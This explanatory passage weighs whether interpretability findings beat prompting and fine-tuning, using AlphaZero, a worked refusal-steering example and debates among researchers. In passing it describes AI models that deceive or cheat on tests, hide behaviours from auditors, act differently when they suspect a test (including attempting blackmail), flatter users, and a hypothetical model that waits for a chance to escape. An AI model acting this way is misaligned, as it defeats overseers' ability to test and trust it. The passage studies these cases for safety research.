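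The researchers used optimisation to look for directions in AlphaZero's activations along which the lines of play it preferred consistently scored higher than weaker lines it had considered. This required no human labels, because AlphaZero's own search supplied both sets of lines. They then filtered the directions for novelty, by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and for teachability, by checking whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each remaining concept, they chose chess positions that illustrated it, together with AlphaZero's solutions.

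Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. They first tried to solve a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better after studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues call the human study a preliminary proof of concept.

The AlphaZero case depends more on the internals of the model under study than the other practical cases here. The directions come from AlphaZero's activations, and another network could learn from the examples selected with them. It is less clear what the grandmasters learned, because they saw positions and moves rather than a definition of the concept. They may have picked up something broader, such as a greater willingness to consider the kinds of move AlphaZero tends to play.

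The improvement could also come from practice or chance. If each player had an even chance of doing better the second time, all four would improve about 6% of the time, and familiarity with the format would make this more likely. The study had no group that practised on positions chosen without the concept directions. A natural baseline would be to show players positions where AlphaZero's move surprises strong players, along with its solutions, for the same amount of time. Grandmasters already learn from chess programs by studying their moves, so this kind of comparison is needed to tell whether looking inside AlphaZero taught them anything more.

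## How to judge whether a stable finding has practical value

The chess study doesn't show whether the concept directions helped players, because no group spent the same time studying AlphaZero's moves without them. Researchers have replicated many other findings about model internals often enough to trust them, but nobody has made a similar comparison to show whether they are useful.

### Six claims about one finding

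People often run together several claims about a direction or feature, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The finding recurs | Repeat the analysis with new prompts, random seeds or models |
| It is causal | Change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes |
| It is specific | Check that unrelated behaviours stay the same |
| It predicts new cases | Predict what the model does with inputs from another source |
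| It improves a task | Compare the result with the unmodified model |
| It improves the task more than the best rival does | Compare it with the rival at equal cost |

Only the last claim is about marginal value, and it can be false even when the first four are true. Suppose researchers find a direction for answering in French, and it turns up in every model they try. Adding it makes a model answer in French without changing the content of its answers. Reading it before the reply begins predicts the reply's language in 99% of new conversations. It also improves a task, because a French company could use it with a model that tends to answer in English. But the company could get the same result by writing "Answer in French" in the system prompt, so the direction has no marginal value for that task.

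The first four claims don't imply one another either. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so a finding can recur without being causal. Adding the refusal direction reliably causes refusals, but adding it at high strength also makes the model refuse benign requests, so the effect isn't specific. Recurrence may not show that a model learned anything, since SAEs also find features in networks with random weights.

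How stable a finding has to be depends on its use. A company that trains a new probe for each model doesn't need the probe's direction to stay the same, but it needs the probe to work on next month's requests. A doctor reading an explanation of a diagnosis needs more stability. Orgad and colleagues warn that people lose trust in explanations that change with the random seed or with small changes to the input, especially when those explanations guide treatment.

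A method can also be useful without explaining anything. The probes that Google added to Gemini are worth running if they catch enough attacks for their cost, even if nobody knows what their directions represent. An explanation could still help the company predict when a probe will fail. For example, an engineer who discovers that a probe relies on question marks knows to test it on harmful questions and harmless instructions.

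### Why a stable finding can fail in use

The text may already contain the information found in a model's activations. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, activations encoded harmfulness, but a small classifier that read only the text caught about as many harmful prompts. Training a text classifier on the same labels reveals this problem.

An intervention's side effects can cancel its gain. Researchers can easily miss this if they measure only the target behaviour on a single set of prompts, so the comparison has to include whatever else the intervention might damage.

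A tool may also report the topic of the input when the user wants to know why the model made its decision, as the SAE features in Pando seemed to. To check for this, researchers can give the same description of a car to two models, one that uses the brand in its decision and one that doesn't. If the tool's output is the same for both, the user can't tell from it which model uses the brand.

Sometimes an interpretability tool's output is correct but the user can't act on it. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a developer trying to fix a fault who learns only that "layers 7 and 9 interact together". A radiologist who sees which pixels influenced a diagnosis still doesn't know whether the model relied on anything medically relevant. AI agents have similar trouble, as the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench showed. Having the same users do the task with and without the tool shows whether it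 helps them. Orgad and colleagues consider such studies essential because earlier research suggests that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance.

A finding can hold across all the data researchers tried and still fail on other data. The "living room" feature worked on English prompts but missed most of the French ones. Repeating the experiment with ten random seeds would not reveal this failure if all ten runs used English prompts.

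### A procedure, and an invented case

Suppose a company runs an open-weight chatbot that refuses too many harmless requests. An engineer proposes subtracting some of the refusal direction from its activations.

The first step is to state the task without mentioning internals, so that methods that don't use them can be compared on it. For example, the task could be "refuse fewer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones" rather than "weaken the refusal direction".

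The company then chooses its measures and decides how much harm it will tolerate before seeing any results. Its main measure is the share of benign requests that the chatbot refuses, and it allows the share of harmful requests refused to fall by at most 4 percentage points. If it set this limit after seeing the results, people could choose one that suited their favourite method.

The engineer should tune the baselines before tuning the steering. Otherwise, he may stop improving the system prompt as soon as steering is ahead. This order can also save work, since a better prompt may solve the problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly advises researchers to try prompting, simple steering, probes and reading the chain of thought first, and to turn to more complicated methods only when these fail.

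Both methods should get the same amount of tuning. Suppose the engineer has 200 benign and 200 harmful prompts for development, and tries 20 wordings of the system prompt and 20 combinations of layer and steering strength. Picking the best of 20 makes either method look better than it is. If all 20 wordings had a true refusal rate of 7% on benign requests and their errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 4% on 200 prompts. The final test therefore uses 1,000 new prompts, half benign and half harmful, including some from recent conversations with customers.

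| Version | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12% (60 of 500) | 95% (475 of 500) |
| New system prompt | 7% (35 of 500) | 94% (470 of 500) |
| Steering | 6% (30 of 500) | 88% (440 of 500) |

Steering halves over-refusal compared with the unchanged chatbot. A paper that left out the new prompt could truthfully report this, and the result would sound impressive.

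The new prompt does nearly as well, and the difference of one percentage point could easily be noise. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.07 × 0.93/500 + 0.06 × 0.94/500) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of the prompt to 4 points in favour of steering. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, the engineer would need about 9,500 benign prompts for each method.

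The results aren't independent, because both methods were tested on the same 500 prompts, so counting the prompts on which they disagree usually gives a more precise comparison. In the case most favourable to steering, it would have answered every benign request that the new prompt answered, plus five more. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either method, all five would favour the same one about 6% of the time, so even this case is not strong evidence for steering.

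The company should use the new prompt because steering makes the chatbot answer too many harmful requests. It answers 60 with steering and 30 with the new prompt. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Compared with no change, refusals of harmful requests fall by 1 point with the new prompt (90% confidence interval −1.4 to 3.4) and by 7 points with steering (4.1 to 9.9). These intervals put the new prompt within the company's limit and steering over it.

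A company with other priorities might decide differently. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. If the one-point gain were real, steering would prevent 999 wrongful refusals and allow six more harmful answers over 100,000 requests. The company would choose steering if it thought a harmful answer was less than about 170 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. It has to make this judgement about harm whichever methods it compares.

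The engineer should also check that he tested steering fairly. A lower strength might preserve more correct refusals, so he should have picked the strongest setting that stayed within the limit on the development prompts. He could also test the new prompt together with weak steering, because a company that already has a good prompt needs to know what steering adds to it.

The report on the test should include the uncertainty in the results and the computation and engineering work each method requires. The standard errors are calculated as if the prompts were independent, so they would be too small if the 500 benign prompts were ten rewordings of each of 50 questions. A longer system prompt adds a little computation to every request. Steering adds almost none, but engineers have to modify the software that runs the model and retune the vector whenever the model changes.

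Even if every sample of prompts gave nearly the same refusal direction, the company would still be better off with the new system prompt. If steering had worked better, the engineer would have needed to test a different vector of the same size before crediting the finding, since that vector might have worked just as well.

### When ordinary machine learning should be enough

Fair comparisons take a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance where internal methods might outperform the baselines. Marks proposes a rule of thumb that if a problem is easy to bring out and recognise in a model's behaviour, ordinary machine learning will probably solve it at least as well as interpretability, because developers can collect examples and train against the behaviour. He applies this to steering, building accurate classifiers and resisting jailbreaks.

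Marks thinks interpretability has a better chance when something blocks the ordinary approach. Developers may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad, for example because the model has information that its code cheats on a test and the reviewers don't. Or they may be unable to get the right data. Marks imagines a model that behaves well until it encounters evidence of a real opportunity to escape, evidence so hard to fake that no test could include it. On every input the developers can produce, this model behaves just like a trustworthy one. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability. Both arguments identify a limit of behavioural tests, but neither is evidence that current interpretability tools can overcome it.

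The evidence on steering fits the rule well, since prompts usually work better than steering vectors for producing visible properties, such as mentioning a topic. The evidence on jailbreak robustness fits less well. The training method that Yu and colleagues built on the refusal direction did better on average than other adversarial training and used much less compute, although it is still ordinary fine-tuning in most respects. The rule therefore seems more reliable for judging which problems ordinary methods can solve than for judging which method solves them with the least compute.

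Hiring bias is another awkward case, because editing activations worked where instructions failed, even though differences in interview rates are easy to measure. Marks, who worked on the study, finds the result compelling but says he can't justify it within his own framework. He also thinks he is more likely to have missed a strong baseline in this case.

A hidden problem doesn't guarantee an advantage for internal methods either. The models in AuditBench concealed their behaviours, but varied prompts still exposed them more often than white-box tools did. Hiding a behaviour from direct questions is a much weaker obstacle than the one Marks describes, in which no available input reveals the problem. Researchers can't easily test that case, because they need to know the right answer to score a method, and if they trained a model to misbehave on a known trigger, they could use the trigger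 to expose the problem.

### Whether success on a task shows that a finding is true

Marks also wants practical applications because they help researchers catch their own mistakes. His example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The maps looked convincing, but researchers later found that one popular technique produced equally convincing maps for a network with random weights. An illusory finding like this should fail when somebody tries to use it. Checks such as testing a technique on a random network can also expose illusions, but researchers often invent the right check only after the mistake has spread.

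He also worries about findings that are true but too slight to matter. He compares them to research on truth serum, which some neuroscientists have long hoped to develop. As far as he knows, nothing inspired by neuroscience works better than alcohol. Neuroscientists may have learned a lot that is relevant, but without a comparison it is hard to tell how close they are to beating alcohol.

Marks thinks an artificial application is good enough for judging a finding, as long as every method works under the same restrictions, such as having no biographies of male nurses. Without restrictions, a rival could collect those biographies or have a language model write them, and he expects that his own method, SHIFT, would then lose. A company choosing a method therefore needs the unrestricted comparison, even though the restricted one is good evidence about a finding.

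Even a fair comparison is only as informative as its baselines. Marks later learned that training a classifier on the biographies with the gendered words deleted is competitive with SHIFT. He now worries that SHIFT is just a complicated way of deleting words. Resolving that worry would require finding a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails.

Success on a task is stronger evidence that the method works than that the explanation behind it is right. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, editing models with partly random SAEs worked about as well as with normal ones, so success at editing doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's true features. Failure doesn't show that the explanation is wrong either, because a method based on a correct finding can still work less well than a prompt, as in the invented example of a direction for French.

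The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* similarly distinguishes true findings from useful ones. Testing a finding on an objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, but a true finding may still be useless, so the task should also relate to a goal that matters.

### Proxy tasks that drift from the goal

Google DeepMind's team builds its research process around such tasks. The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to turn out well. For each project, it picks a smaller goal that serves this aim, called a *North Star*, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a *proxy task* they can measure today, such as suppressing this behaviour in a current model. The team considers a proxy good if success on it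 would make researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star.

The team regrets not having worked this way on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2024 it mostly measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with few active features. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful, though lower error seemed like progress. The team says it learned far more from testing SAE probes on unfamiliar data, where they mostly failed to beat ordinary probes. It mentions one partial exception, a study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

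A proxy can stop tracking its goal once people work hard to improve their scores on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Suppose 90% of the lies in a benchmark come with an admission, but only 5% of the lies in real use do. Making the detector better at recognising admissions could raise its detection rate on the benchmark to as much as 90%, but it would still catch at most 5% of the lies in real use.

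The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could mislead them, and to replace it when it stops tracking the goal. That failure is hard to notice, but a second test from a different source can help reveal it, provided nobody uses that test during development. If the proxy score rises from 70% to 90% while the second score stays at 40%, the method is probably learning the quirks of the proxy.

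A poor proxy can also make black-box methods look better than they are. The anti-bias prompts for hiring worked only in simple tests. Black-box methods should have to pass the same second test.

Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness shows how hard it can be to choose a proxy. According to Google DeepMind's account, several steering vectors stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, so silence about testing was too weak a criterion for choosing between vectors. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been worse, because that vector might itself cause misbehaviour, and the researchers wanted to measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of relying on them during the research.

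A different objection is that proxy tasks displace the attempt to understand models. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes between how much researchers learn about a model and how much they improve a chosen measure. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. He expects the second to become the dominant standard, because improvement in a number is easier to recognise. Interpretability researchers would then have to do the extra work of studying internals while competing against people who don't, and only research that beat the baselines would survive, whether or not anyone learned from it.

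A practical comparison should count a method's extra burden in full, since the user bears it. But that burden is a reason to score understanding separately. Google DeepMind's team thinks that proxy tasks can also measure understanding. Researchers can use their explanation to predict something, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, and then check. For instance, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests. For this kind of research, the team considers making a prediction that could easily have been wrong more important than beating other methods.

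Yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders may fail both as explanations and as practical tools, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and a description may mention thoughts the model never had. The first point is a fair criticism of them as explanations. The second matters less in practice when users can check what the descriptions suggest. Anthropic's researchers found faulty training data by following up descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6, and the fault was visible in the data regardless of how reliable the descriptions were. Inaccurate descriptions are a more serious problem when nobody can check them, as with a claim that a model secretly suspected a test.

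### Findings that have no use yet

David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to the DeepMind team's change of direction with a story about glassmakers. By 1600, craftsmen in Murano, near Venice, were making spectacle lenses, which had an obvious practical use. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass for a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau argues that AI gives scientists a similar chance to study what thinking is, because they can inspect every calculation in a system that seems to think.

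The story also supports Marks. Before anyone had to believe what Galileo saw in the sky, he had shown that his telescope beat the naked eye at spotting distant ships, which people could check by waiting for the ships to arrive. He also wasn't looking at random. A reader pointed out that Galileo was already engaged with the great scientific disputes of his time, and Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and revised the passage.

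A commenter on the Google DeepMind essay defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. In the essay, the team responds to a similar objection. It accepts that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and that part of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. But it thinks such research is already too common relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period and then looking for a task that could confirm the results. The team often aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and says the right length varies.

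In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts also points to fields that people wrongly dismissed. They considered number theory useless until modern encryption depended on it, and they thought neural networks were a dead end. These examples show that dismissing a field can be a mistake, but not how often it is one, because they leave out the fields that stayed useless.

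His more direct argument is that interpretability has already improved models. In 2013, two researchers used a new way of tracing an image classifier's outputs to design a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of *induction heads*, components that continue a pattern by looking back to its earlier occurrence in the text, led to better versions of a rival type of language model. In these cases the finding gave designers an idea, and the resulting design could be tested against others. Such a test can show that the design is good, but not whether the designers needed the finding. Establishing that takes historical evidence, which the procedure for the refusal case doesn't provide. Orgad and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that this kind of influence is less common than citation counts imply, because most citations of interpretability papers don't credit them with any change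 to training, architecture or evaluation.

Potts is more sceptical about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and the company fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a finding about its internals, so Potts felt he still had no success story for safety. His standard seems to shift here, because he counts informal analysis as interpretability when it improves models, but doesn't count the informal analysis that found the causes of the flattery. He was also writing before Anthropic published its work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is closer to the kind of success he wanted.

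If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise. This is consistent with both Marks and Bau, since a method can be a poor choice for this year's risk assessment and still deserve research funding.

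Orgad and colleagues suggest describing findings that fall between curiosity and practical use by rating how precisely the work specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. A remark that a direction "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Instructions to subtract a certain vector at a certain layer are precise, but untested if nobody has tried them on a real task. They don't require every paper to score highly, and they value exploratory work that others can build on.

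The right test also depends on who would act on the finding. A developer who wants to change a model's outputs should compare the method with prompting and fine-tuning. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model needs explanations that lead to better decisions. A regulator needs to know whether interpretability makes oversight possible at a lower cost than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. A finding could be worthless to the developer but valuable to the regulator, so a claim that it is useful should name who would use it and what they would otherwise do.
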